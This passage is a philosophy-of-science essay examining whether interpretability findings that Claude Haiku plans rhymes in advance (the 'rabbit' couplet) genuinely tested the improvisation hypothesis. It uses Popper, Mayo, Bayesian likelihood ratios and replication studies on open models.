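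Rhyme and meaning do seem to select the word together, as the researchers expected, but earlier than they expected. In their summary of the mechanism, Lindsey and colleagues write that the model uses the poem's "semantic and rhyming constraints" to determine its candidates. Anthropic's post likewise describes the candidates as on-topic words that would rhyme with "grab it".

The evidence is stronger for rhyme than for meaning. The graph shows a path from "it" through the sound features to the candidates, and suppressing the sound turned "rabbit" into "jaguar". The researchers also steered planned words, but they describe no comparable experiment for meaning, such as suppressing "carrot" to see whether "rabbit" disappeared from the newline.

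"Habit" complicates the claim that the candidates are on topic, because it has no special connection with carrots. A word may become a candidate mostly because of its sound. Meaning might then affect which candidate the model is more likely to use, and the carrot is an obvious reason for that to be "rabbit". Sound and meaning would still jointly select the word before the line begins, but in two stages. Changing the opening line so that someone grabs a cigarette would help test this. "Habit" would then be the more natural ending, so if meaning already plays a part at the newline, the "habit" features should be stronger there than the "rabbit" features.

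The researchers ruled out pure improvisation for this couplet, but their experiments don't show that the choice of rhyme is settled before the end of the line. The model starts the line with at least two candidates. By "like" it is already writing towards "rabbit", but the researchers don't trace when "habit" drops out, or how much "starving" adds to the final choice. They found several pathways working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied, and they locate "important components" of this circuit on the newline, which leaves room for others elsewhere. The circuit they expected could exist in a weaker form alongside the plan, adding some support for "rabbit" at the last moment.

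Team members differed in how broadly they described the expectation that failed. In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's post, the team member who replied limited it to planning in poetry. Ameisen described it more broadly, telling Latent Space that one could easily have imagined a model that did everything these models do by being very good at predicting the next token, without ever representing where its text was heading. Learning that Haiku does represent this was "a pretty big update" for Ameisen.

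## Whether the finding tested the improvisation hypothesis

The researchers guessed that Haiku improvises its rhymes, then saw something else. Whether this tested their hypothesis depends partly on what the hypothesis ruled out and how likely they were to notice if that happened.

### Tests, illustrations and measurements

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Science*, recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had not seen the child, but he immediately attributed the case to inferiority feelings. Popper came to think that Adler's theory could explain anything people did. It could explain a man who pushes a child into the water and a man who gives his life to save one equally well.

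Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place, and astronomers could check this during an eclipse. Finding no shift would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people would have expected to fail if they hadn't known the theory. He also held that a genuine test of a theory is an attempt to refute it.

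Deborah Mayo (2006), a philosopher of statistics, objects that Popper relied on deductive logic alone and so could never say that a false theory would probably have failed a given test. Under Mayo's own severity requirement, stated in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that probably would have exposed it if it were false. Mayo also gives a minimal version in *Severe Testing* (2019), where a conjecture hasn't passed a severe test if people keep it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it. After a week of heavy rain, a dry ceiling is good evidence that the roof is sound, but on a sunny day it is no evidence, because the ceiling would be dry even if the roof leaked.

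A test in this sense differs from an illustration, which uses a case chosen because it fits. The published paper's diagram of the carrot couplet illustrates planning, since the researchers chose it knowing what it contained. Their first tracing of the graph may still have been a test.

A test also differs from a measurement, which estimates a quantity and need not have a possible result that would count against a hypothesis. The team injected words into 25 poems and measured how often the line ended in the injected word, which was 70% of the time. If someone had said beforehand that a rate below 50% would count against planning, the experiment would also have been a test.

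### The argument that it was a test

The argument has four premises:

1. The team proposed improvisation before it looked at the graph.
2. If Haiku improvised the couplet, features for particular rhyme words should not have been active before the second line began.
3. The graph could have shown such features or shown none.
4. It showed them.

If all four hold, the team exposed improvisation to a result that it ruled out, and got that result.

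Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had set out to show that the model didn't plan, but this motive doesn't keep the test from meeting Mayo's requirement. Popper distrusted people who look for confirmations, because they usually find them. Mayo's requirement, though, depends on whether the procedure would probably have revealed planning if the model did plan, whatever the researchers hoped to find.

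Work on other models supports the third premise. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They broke the model's activity into features with sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders, and found none that met their criteria for planning. In the circuit behind "habit", one group of features responded to sounds and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last word. This circuit is very close to the one Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku.

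Hanna and Ameisen got a similar result for the Qwen-3 models, using attribution graphs built from transcoders that each imitate a single layer. The larger models begin the second line with little planning. Near its end, features for "near the end of a line" make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study, so the result did not come from sceptics using a method designed to miss planning.

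Researchers who trace circuits in couplets can therefore find improvisation. However, these results came from other models and somewhat different tools, so they don't show how clearly Haiku's transcoder would have revealed an improvised line.

### No agreed sign of failure

Popper wrote in a footnote that real support for a theory can come only from attempts to refute it, and that for these people must agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. The Anthropic team has published no such agreement. The newline might have held features for the sound of "grab it" but for no particular word, or features for small animals in general. Or "rabbit" might have first appeared at "starving", one word before the end. Nobody had said whether the team would have given up the improvisation hypothesis in any of these cases.

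Research on open models suggests that whether a model counts as planning depends heavily on the criterion. Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning only if it points to a particular later word and suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and makes the later word disappear. By that standard, Gemma-2-2B improvised the carrot couplet. Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models, including others from the Gemma 2 family, and concluded that implicit planning is universal. Steering each model towards a different rhyme family at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Their standard is looser because it accepts a rhyme family as the target. A team that fixed no standard in advance could choose either one after seeing its results.

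The team's result was clear-cut, though. At the newline, the model had active features for "rabbit" and "habit", and suppressing "rabbit" changed words well before the rhyme. It's hard to think of a version of improvisation that allows this and still deserves the name. A defender could redefine improvising to include preparing an ending at the newline, but Popper called such moves conventionalist twists and thought they rescue a theory by making it less testable.

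Preregistration might not have helped much here. Rubin (2025) argues that it does not make severity, in Popper's sense, easier to evaluate. That seems right for the carrot couplet, because anyone can work out that the improvisation hypothesis rules out choosing the rhyme word before writing the line, whether or not someone wrote this down in advance.

Timing matters more for severity in Mayo's sense, which depends on how often the procedure would produce a false alarm. If the team would have accepted several different patterns as signs of planning, an improvised line could have looked planned in several ways. Rubin makes the related point that researchers who depart from a registered plan raise the false-alarm rate by an unknown amount.

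### Information the model doesn't use

The second premise claims slightly too much, since a model could hold information about the rhyme at the newline without using it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that many models seem to do this. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the second rhyme word from a model's internal state. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes did much better at the newline than at the tokens after it. The researchers then replaced the state at the newline with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This made Gemma-3-27B switch to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, the swap had almost no effect. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line, even though the newline also held information about the rhyme.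 Ma and Rui suggest that this information may collect there passively, because the newline attends to the rhyme word.

The improvisation hypothesis therefore rules out only rhyme-word features at the newline that affect how the model writes the line, which is narrower than what the second premise states. The graph alone can't establish that Haiku has such features, so the case that the finding tested the hypothesis is stronger if the test includes both the graph and the steering.

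### Other assumptions that could be wrong

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a hypothesis leads to predictions only in combination with other assumptions, including assumptions about how the instruments work. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which.

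Astronomers met this problem twice with Newton's mechanics. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. This led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, some proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan doesn't exist, and astronomers had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

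The prediction that "rabbit" would be absent from the newline depends on the improvisation hypothesis and at least three other assumptions: that the transcoder's features correspond to something in Haiku, that the researchers labelled those features correctly, and that the couplet is typical of how Haiku rhymes.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives some reason to doubt the transcoder, with evidence from a toy network and preliminary evidence from real language models. Cross-layer transcoders and transcoders trained on single layers sometimes produce sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, so the team might have drawn a different graph of the couplet with another tool.

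The feature labels could also be wrong. A feature labeled "rabbit" might respond to a mixture of the animal, the sound and the word. If it mostly represented the sound, its presence at the newline would be compatible with improvisation.

The steering experiment is the best answer to both doubts. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line still rhymed but no longer ended in "rabbit", which would be strange if the features stood mainly for the sound. And if the features were an artifact of the transcoder, changing them should not have led Haiku to write a sensible new line with a different ending.

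Steering has its own assumptions, such as that pushing on a feature doesn't disturb much else in the model. But for steering to wrongly support the graph, a mistake about steering would have to mislead the researchers in the same direction as a mistake about the graph. Researchers also found the "rabbit" plan in Claude Opus 4.6 with another kind of tool, which makes a fault specific to transcoders less likely, though it doesn't settle what happened in Haiku.

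The researchers' statements don't make clear whether they meant that Haiku never plans a rhyme or that it usually improvises. One clear counterexample refutes the first claim, even if the couplet is untypical. But a single couplet is only weak evidence against the second, especially when its first line is this hard to rhyme.

A model could plausibly plan in some places and improvise in others. Nainani and colleagues also ran their procedure on programming problems, and found that Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvisation on similar tasks, sometimes from one token to the next. When sorting a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma because it was preparing to specify that element. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the upcoming "1", the model closed the bracket instead and left the instruction out. The same model had improvised its rhyme for "grab it".

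So the researchers have good grounds for concluding that their prediction failed in this couplet because the improvisation hypothesis was wrong about it, and not because their instruments were faulty, but much weaker grounds for rejecting the hypothesis for Haiku's rhymes in general.

### How much each result would have counted

The third premise is only that the graph could have shown either planning or improvisation. The two results might not have been equally informative. An example with invented error rates shows how large the difference could be.

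Suppose a line is either planned or improvised, and researchers look for planned-word features at the newline. Suppose they find such features in 50% of planned lines and 5% of improvised ones. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under the other, is then

$$\frac{P(\text{found} \mid \text{planned})}{P(\text{found} \mid \text{improvised})} = \frac{0.50}{0.05} = 10$$

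Finding the features favours planning by 10 to 1. If the researchers find none, the ratio in favour of improvisation is

$$\frac{P(\text{not found} \mid \text{improvised})}{P(\text{not found} \mid \text{planned})} = \frac{0.95}{0.50} = 1.9$$

Finding no sign of planning at the newline is weak evidence that a line was improvised, because 50 out of 100 planned lines would show no sign there either.

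The 5% is an assumption. Nobody has measured how often Haiku's transcoder shows planned words in lines that Haiku improvised, which would require lines already known to be improvised. Ma and Rui's results are a reason for caution, because anyone who treated readable rhyme information as a sign of planning would often find planning where there was none. This error is probably less common with attribution graphs, since they keep only features that influence the output.

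The 50% comes from the researchers' remark that they found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated, and it's only a rough guide. They don't give the number of poems or explain how they chose them. More importantly, theirs is a share of all the poems, while the calculation needs a share of the planned ones. If Haiku planned every line, the two are the same. If it planned only 60% of the lines, then with the assumed 5% of false alarms the researchers must have detected 80% of the planned ones, because

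$$0.60 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.50$$

Other error rates give different ratios:

| Planned lines that show features | Improvised lines that show features | Finding features favours planning by | Finding none favours improvisation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 50% | 20% | 2.5 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 80% | 5% | 16 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
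| 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

The strength of a positive finding depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which nobody knows, but that rate has little effect on how weak a negative finding is. If researchers miss half of the planned lines, finding nothing can't favour improvisation by more than 2 to 1, however rare false alarms are. The two results are equally informative only when researchers miss planned lines as rarely as they raise false alarms, as in the last row.

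Mayo distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones, so a likelihood ratio doesn't measure severity, but the same assumed error rates can be used to assess it. If the features had not appeared at the newline, the improvisation hypothesis would have passed a test that wasn't severe, because it had a 50% chance of passing even if it was false. The features did appear, so the claim that Haiku had not improvised passed a fairly severe test, one it had only a 5% chance of passing if false.

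### An expectation the study could hardly confirm

Popper's idea of risk leads to a similar imbalance. Someone who had never heard of the improvisation hypothesis would probably not have expected a language model to have "rabbit" ready at the start of the line. The prediction that it would be absent was therefore fairly safe. If the prediction had come true, it would have given the hypothesis little support, but a failed prediction counts against a hypothesis however safe it looked.

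If the researchers really did set out to show that Haiku doesn't plan, their method was poorly suited to showing it. Had they found no plan at the newline, they would have had little basis for saying that there wasn't one. Lindsey and colleagues recognise the same limit when they discuss safety. They write that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only a very modest reason to think it safe, because they could easily have missed one.

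Repeating the analysis on more poems would have helped, but how much depends on whether the transcoder's misses are independent. If they are, five poems with nothing at the newline would favour "Haiku improvised them all" over "Haiku planned them all" by $1.9^5$, or about 25 to 1. But if the transcoder is generally bad at capturing planned words, it will miss them in one poem after another, and the fifth poem would add little evidence to the first.

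Finding a circuit that improvises would have been better evidence for improvisation than finding nothing at the newline. Nainani and colleagues found such a circuit when they traced "habit" to sounds and themes that came together at the last word, as did Hanna and Ameisen when they saw Qwen-3 look back for its rhyme near the end of the line. In Haiku, even this might not have been conclusive, because a plan could have existed alongside the late circuit.

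The researchers tested the improvisation hypothesis on the carrot couplet, informally and without a recorded criterion, and the hypothesis failed. Evidence against improvisation is not automatically evidence for planning. When astronomers noticed the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, it counted against the Newtonian prediction, but they could not yet use it to test general relativity, which nobody had proposed. Likewise, when the team traced the graph back from "rabbit", its working hypothesis was improvisation, and it had not committed to any prediction from planning.

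The worked example allows only two possibilities, but there were others. Haiku might have represented a word at the newline and not used it until the end of the line, or done something nobody had thought of. Either result would have contradicted the team's guess without fitting the planning hypothesis. The researchers first tested the planning hypothesis itself when they suppressed "rabbit" in Haiku, because the line could have come out unchanged, which would have counted against planning.

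## Whether it supports a planning hypothesis formed afterwards

Lindsey and colleagues settled on planning as their explanation of the couplet after seeing the attribution graph. They report the "rabbit" and "habit" features on the newline, call them consistent with planning, and then describe steering experiments that test the idea. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether forming a hypothesis after seeing the evidence affects how much that evidence supports it.

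### Accommodation and novelty

Someone accommodates evidence by fitting a hypothesis to results they already have, and predicts it by stating the hypothesis before seeing the results. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when someone predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell argued that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. Mill thought that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should carry no special weight with scientists.

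Predictivists disagree about what counts as a prediction. Under temporal novelty, evidence counts if nobody knew of it when the author proposed the hypothesis. Under use-novelty, it counts if the author didn't use it to build the hypothesis, even if it was already known. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, so it was not temporally novel for general relativity. Elie Zahar, an early advocate of use-novelty, held that it still counted because Einstein hadn't used it to build the theory.

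The newline features are novel in both senses for the general planning hypothesis, which is that Haiku represents candidate end words before it starts a line and writes towards them. People had discussed that idea for years, and nobody derived it from this graph. The features are not novel in either sense for the more specific hypothesis that Haiku represents "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline of this couplet, because the team took both words and their location from the graph.

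### Giere's argument and Howson's urn

The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts used in building a hypothesis are not evidence that it is true, because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". If Giere is right, the graph gives no support to the specific version of the planning hypothesis, which was bound to fit because the team was describing what the graph contained.

Colin Howson replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its result. He argued that the experiment could have turned out differently, but a given result either contradicts a stated hypothesis or doesn't, regardless of how someone arrived at the hypothesis.

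Howson's counterexample is an urn containing black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets black 300 times. They then propose that about 30% of the tickets are black. They built this hypothesis entirely from the draws, and yet the draws support it very well. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

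so the true share probably lies between 27% and 33%.

The inference from the urn depends on what the person already knows about urns, such as that every ticket is equally likely to be drawn. The team's inference from the graph also needs background assumptions, and these are less secure. The team has to assume that the transcoder's features are real and their labels roughly right to conclude that Haiku represents "rabbit" on the newline. It also has to assume that the arrows in the graph follow Haiku's own computation if it is to conclude that Haiku uses "rabbit" to write the line. The graph therefore supports both claims, but the one about representation more strongly.

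Mayo found an ambiguity in Giere's argument. A hypothesis built from data will fit them "no matter what", but this could mean no matter what the data are, or no matter whether the hypothesis is true. Mayo's example is a teacher who averages a class's test scores and then hypothesises that the class average is the result. Any set of scores would have produced a hypothesis that fitted them, but a false hypothesis about the average would not have fitted these scores.

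In the couplet, the ambiguity matters most for the middle of the line. The team traced its first graph back from the final word. That graph could have looked the same if Haiku had stored "rabbit" on the newline and not used it until the rhyme, so it is hardly evidence for what the full planning hypothesis says about the words in between. For that part, the team needed the second graph, which it traced from "like", and the steering experiments.

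### Maher's coin flips

Patrick Maher gave predictivists their best-known example. One person watches 99 coin flips, which come out in an apparently random order, then recites the results correctly and says the 100th flip will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first flip, with heads for the 100th, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the 100th flip.

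Maher's explanation is that successful prediction is evidence of a reliable method. Let $P(R)$ be the prior probability that the person has one. The alternative is luck, and 99 lucky guesses in a row have a probability of

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{99} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-30}$$

Even if $P(R)$ were one in a billion billion, a reliable method would still be hundreds of billions of times more probable than luck. Someone who recites known results gives no such evidence.

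If someone had predicted in 2024 that Haiku would store "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break of this couplet, the graph would have been evidence about that person's understanding of language models as well as about Haiku. Their views on other questions, such as how models plan computer code, would then have deserved more attention. The Anthropic team can't claim this credit because it guessed wrong, so its further claims about Haiku have to rest on the graph and the steering alone.

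Marc Lange argued that the example is really about whether the flips show a pattern, not about prediction. If the 99 flips strictly alternated between tails and heads, someone who had only watched them could forecast the next flip about as credibly as someone who had predicted them all, because the pattern would be visible. In Maher's version, the observed flips look like an arbitrary conjunction, a list of unrelated facts in which the truth of one is no evidence about the next. Lange thinks accommodation is suspect because it tends to produce such lists.

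The main parts of the planning account support each other. If Haiku has "rabbit" available before the line starts, this helps explain both why it writes "like" and why it ends the line with "rabbit", so evidence for one part makes the other more credible. The team also suspects that the feature favouring the fragments "ra" and "bit" regulates the model's confidence, but this could be false without affecting the rest of the account, and the evidence for planning doesn't support it.

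### Overfitting and free parameters

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued that the danger of accommodation is overfitting. Real data contain noise, so a theory that fits every detail has probably been shaped by accidents that won't recur. They imagine two scientists with the same data, Penny Predictor, who builds a theory from part of it and predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds a theory from all of it. Penny's success on the remaining data is evidence that she didn't overfit, whereas Annie could have overfitted without anyone noticing.

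One way to measure the danger is the Akaike information criterion. For a model $M$ with $k$ adjustable parameters, whose best-fitting version is $L(M)$, the score is

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

A model with 3 parameters and a log-probability of −20 scores −23. A model with 10 parameters might fit better, with a log-probability of −16, but it scores −26, so the 3-parameter model should predict new data more accurately.

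Nobody can calculate such a score for an attribution graph, but the researchers made many adjustable choices when they interpreted one, such as which features to group and what to call each group. The main claim, that "rabbit" is active on the newline and affects the ending, depends on few of these choices, while the finished diagram depends on many more, so overfitting is a more serious worry for the diagram's details than for the main claim.

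Hitchcock and Sober conclude that prediction is sometimes, but not always, better evidence for a theory than a fit to known data. If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or if others can score both theories directly, it doesn't matter which of them predicted the data. That knowledge is useful to people who can't inspect how a theory was built. Readers of the rhyme study are partly in that position, because they can explore the published graph but can't rerun Haiku or its transcoder.

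John Worrall's account shows which parts of the graph count as fitted. Worrall divides a theory into a core and parameters that the core leaves open. The core of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave, and the wavelength of sodium light is a parameter. Physicists can work out the wavelength from the bright and dark fringes that sodium light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes then support the claim that sodium light is a wave with that wavelength only if there are other reasons to think light is a wave.

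The core of the planning hypothesis requires Haiku to represent particular end words before it begins the line. It doesn't specify which words, how many, or which token holds them. The team took those details ("rabbit", "habit" and the newline) from the graph, and to that extent fitted its account to the data. But the team didn't have to adjust the hypothesis to explain why any such words were present that early, because the core already implies that they would be. On Worrall's account, this part of the finding supports planning directly, even though the team thought of planning as an explanation only afterwards.

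Accommodation can also lead people to rescue a theory with awkward additions. Chemists once held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. When some materials were found to gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. The planning account needed no addition this awkward to explain the carrot couplet. But to apply it to all of Haiku's rhymes, a defender would have to add that the transcoder missed the planned words in about half of the poems.

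### The view that timing is irrelevant

John Maynard Keynes agreed with Mill and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought hypotheses proposed before the evidence seem stronger because people usually have some reason for proposing them, and that reason supports the hypothesis in addition to the new evidence. If the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it first adds no support.

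There were reasons to expect planning before anyone traced the graph. Chess networks looked ahead, next-token training can reward preparation, and some readers thought language models wrote poems too good to be improvised. These reasons count in favour of planning even though the Anthropic team preferred another guess. For Keynes, two teams with the same background knowledge should draw the same conclusion from the same graph, even if one had expected planning and the other improvisation.

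Howson used probabilities to show why fitted hypotheses nevertheless tend to do worse. A hypothesis with its free parameters filled in can't be more probable than the same hypothesis with them left open. Suppose a researcher gives the general planning hypothesis a probability of 30% before seeing the graph and thinks that, if Haiku plans, there is one chance in three that the plan is on the newline. The specific version then starts at

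$$0.30 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.10$$

A rival theory might also start at 30% but imply the newline without any adjustment. If both theories fit the graph equally well, the rival remains three times as probable as the adjusted theory. It had this advantage before the graph was considered, so the advantage isn't a reward for prediction, and calculating it doesn't require knowing when either theory was proposed.

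Some philosophers even see an advantage in fitting a hypothesis to existing data (accommodation). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Dellsen that people are less likely to have manipulated data that they did not predict. The argument has some force here because the team had no planning theory to protect when it first labelled features on the newline, so it had little reason to see "rabbit" where there was only a vague feature for animals.

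Keynes and Howson seem right that the date of a hypothesis doesn't change how well the evidence supports it. The newline features support the planning hypothesis to the extent that they are more probable if it is true than if it is false. But the hypothesis's history still matters to readers who can't check everything, because knowing it helps them judge where the explanation may have been fitted to the data. They have most reason to suspect this in the fine detail and the choice of the newline, and least in the claim that some rhyme words were active early.

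### The interventions as predictions

When the researchers began steering, they already had a hypothesis about Haiku that made predictions, and they had fixed the feature labels and groupings before measuring any effects. Lindsey and colleagues also say they tried to choose their case studies before running such validation experiments. If they did so here, they did not choose the couplet because it responded well to steering. The steering results are therefore use-novel for both forms of the planning hypothesis.

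However, the researchers had some freedom in how they steered. Jacopin, who tested the rhyme result on small open models, points out that the original paper gives no numerical strength for the steering. Across Jacopin's combinations of models and transcoders, the most effective strength varied from 1 to 25. In one combination, swapping a single injected feature changed the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline. A team that can adjust the strength until it sees an effect is fitting a parameter, though it still can't choose which sensible line the model writes in response.

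The experiments also differed in how easily they could have failed if Haiku did not plan. The table puts the riskiest first.

| What the researchers did | What would have counted against planning | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed "rabbit" and looked at the words before the rhyme | The same words leading up to the end | Very little, since the new line made sense |
| Steered at one token after another | An effect mainly near the end of the line | A word stored on the newline but used only for the rhyme |
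| Injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems | The word appearing at once, or not at all | A mechanism that works when researchers trigger it but that the model rarely uses |
| Suppressed "rabbit" and looked at the last word | A line that still ended in "rabbit" | A push against "rabbit" that lasted to the end of the line |
| Suppressed the rhyme sound | A line that still rhymed | Improvisation, which also needs the sound |
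| Checked features before the layer where steering ends | Nothing, because the method fixes the result | The method |

The experiment on the words before the rhyme comes first because every rival hypothesis predicts that it will fail. A model that improvises hasn't yet chosen "rabbit", so it can't write towards it, and a model that stores the word without using it would write the same words before the rhyme even if the stored word were changed.

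Jacopin's results better show the risk of steering at one token after another. In three small-model setups, Jacopin injected randomly chosen features at each position in the prompt. The effect was largest at the final token, right before the output, in 10 of 10 draws in one setup, 9 of 10 in another and 6 of 10 in the third. A feature that pushes towards a word seems to have the most effect where the model is about to output a word. In Haiku, steering with "green" worked only at the newline, so it was probably not an ordinary push of this kind.

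Injecting "green" was also more likely to fail than it seems. In another of Jacopin's experiments, researchers injected a word at the newline and small models then wrote a whole line. In 703 of 720 samples the injected word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme six words later didn't change. Haiku instead put "green" at the end and wrote a suitable line leading up to it. It therefore has a mechanism that uses a word at the newline as the target for the end of the line, which these small models appear to lack.

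But the "green" experiment shows only that this mechanism exists, and doesn't show that the model normally uses it. Training would be unlikely to produce a mechanism the model never used, so the experiment is indirect evidence of normal planning. The experiment on the words before the rhyme, which suppressed Haiku's own plan, is the riskiest test and the most relevant to normal behaviour, and the planning account of this couplet depends mainly on it.

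### Tests on other models

After March 2025, the hypothesis, the couplet, the planned words and their location were public. Other researchers could look for the same pattern in models whose inner workings nobody knew yet. A negative result in one of those models can refute the idea that language models in general rhyme this way, though not the claim about Haiku.

Nainani and colleagues set the clearest standard for concluding that a model did not plan, and under their strict criteria Gemma-2-2B improvised the carrot couplet. They also had a "can't say" category for cases such as a target word that already appears in the prompt, or steering that produces nonsense. When no feature met the criteria for any of the words before the rhyme, the researchers examined the circuit behind "habit" by hand. It had about 26,000 feature activations and accounted for at least 60% of the model's preference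 for the word. This makes it less likely that they missed the important part, though they would still have missed a plan that no feature captured.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and came to nearly the opposite conclusion about models in general. For each of ten rhyme families, they had Claude write 105 opening lines. They used 85 to find a direction in each tested model's internal state that separates one rhyme family from another, and kept the other 20 for testing. Testing on separate lines guards against overfitting, as Penny Predictor's method does, although they also selected the layer and position with the largest effect. After a line ending in "wing", for example, Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they added the direction for the "light" rhyme family at the last word of that line, it wrote "Soaring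 above bathed in a golden light".

Changing the rhyme in this way isn't enough to show planning, since it would also affect an improvising model that looks back at "wing" for its sound. Maar and colleagues therefore took the second lines the models had written, removed the opening line and the last word, and asked the models to fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict, so the middle of the line had to some extent prepared for the rhyme.

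Even so, their result is compatible with a more sophisticated kind of improvisation, which a LessWrong writer described in 2023. In this kind, a model just learns that lines following "-ight" words often contain phrases such as "bathed in a golden". Such a model would meet their looser standard, but it would not be planning in the sense of the hypothesis about Haiku.

Hanna and Ameisen tested more directly whether the middle of a line helps set up the ending. They collected 985 opening lines and studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. This is forward planning, at least for a sound. The words in between also changed, but a model steered towards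 the new rhyme was just as likely to reach it from the original words as from the altered ones. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that these models plan forward but not backward when they complete couplets.

This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, who also studied Qwen-3 models, but the two tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed the opening line, so even slight preparation for the rhyme could produce an above-chance result. Hanna and Ameisen kept the opening line and continued steering, so the model already had strong information about the rhyme, and the middle of the next line had to add to that information to have an effect. Qwen-3 probably does prepare a little for a rhyme sound, but too little to make much difference when the sound is available anyway.

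The same Qwen-3 models plan backward in easier cases. When the 14-billion-parameter model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" lead it to write "an" instead of "a". In a small minority of couplets, it also has features for a specific rhyme word shortly before writing it, such as "night" before "in the night". Planning a short phrase may be an early form of the planning Haiku does over a whole line.

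### Where the plan is stored

Ma and Rui swapped internal states without needing a transcoder, and their results help show where models keep the rhyme. When they replaced the states in every layer at the newline at once, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme 67% of the time, while the 13 other models did so 0% to 7% of the time. Replacing the states at the last word of the opening line worked in most of those 13, including Llama-3.1-70B, which switched 75% of the time.

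In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui also saw the rhyme information move from the last word of the opening line to the newline after it. In the early layers, replacing the last word changed the rhyme, while replacing the newline did little. Around layer 30, this reversed. Five attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, accounted for about 90% of the newline's effect. The reversal partly answers the worry that the model may not normally use the information researchers manipulate, because once the last word has lost its influence, the model must be getting the rhyme from somewhere else. But Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally reads the newline's information or is influenced by it only when researchers insert it. They also tested only five pairs of prompts, and measured whether the rhyme switched, not whether the model had planned a particular word.

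Maar and colleagues' results point to the same location. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. In the four couplets they examined in Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect. Attribution graphs do not explain attention, so these studies fill a gap in the account of Haiku, though only by analogy.

An attempted replication shows how treating the location as a free parameter can lead to a mistaken claim of planning. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at one token after another, using prompts that stopped just before the rhyme. In Gemma, injecting "around" had almost no effect until the final token, where the word's probability rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457. The peak resembled the one in Haiku, but an improvising model would have shown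 it too, because the model was about to output the rhyme. The first version of the paper called this position "the planning site". In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin corrected the term and reported that the newline has no causal effect in either model. The paper also traced the signal to particular attention heads, the most important of them in layer 21 of Gemma, but measured their response on only one prompt for each transcoder.

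Jacopin's follow-up study removed the main alternative explanations for a negative result. Its final experiment didn't depend on transcoders, and the models wrote the whole line. Jacopin replaced the model's entire internal state at the newline with the state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, or 0.9%, compared with 4 lines without the replacement. Jacopin says this limits the scope of the Haiku result but doesn't refute it, since the models are far smaller than Haiku.

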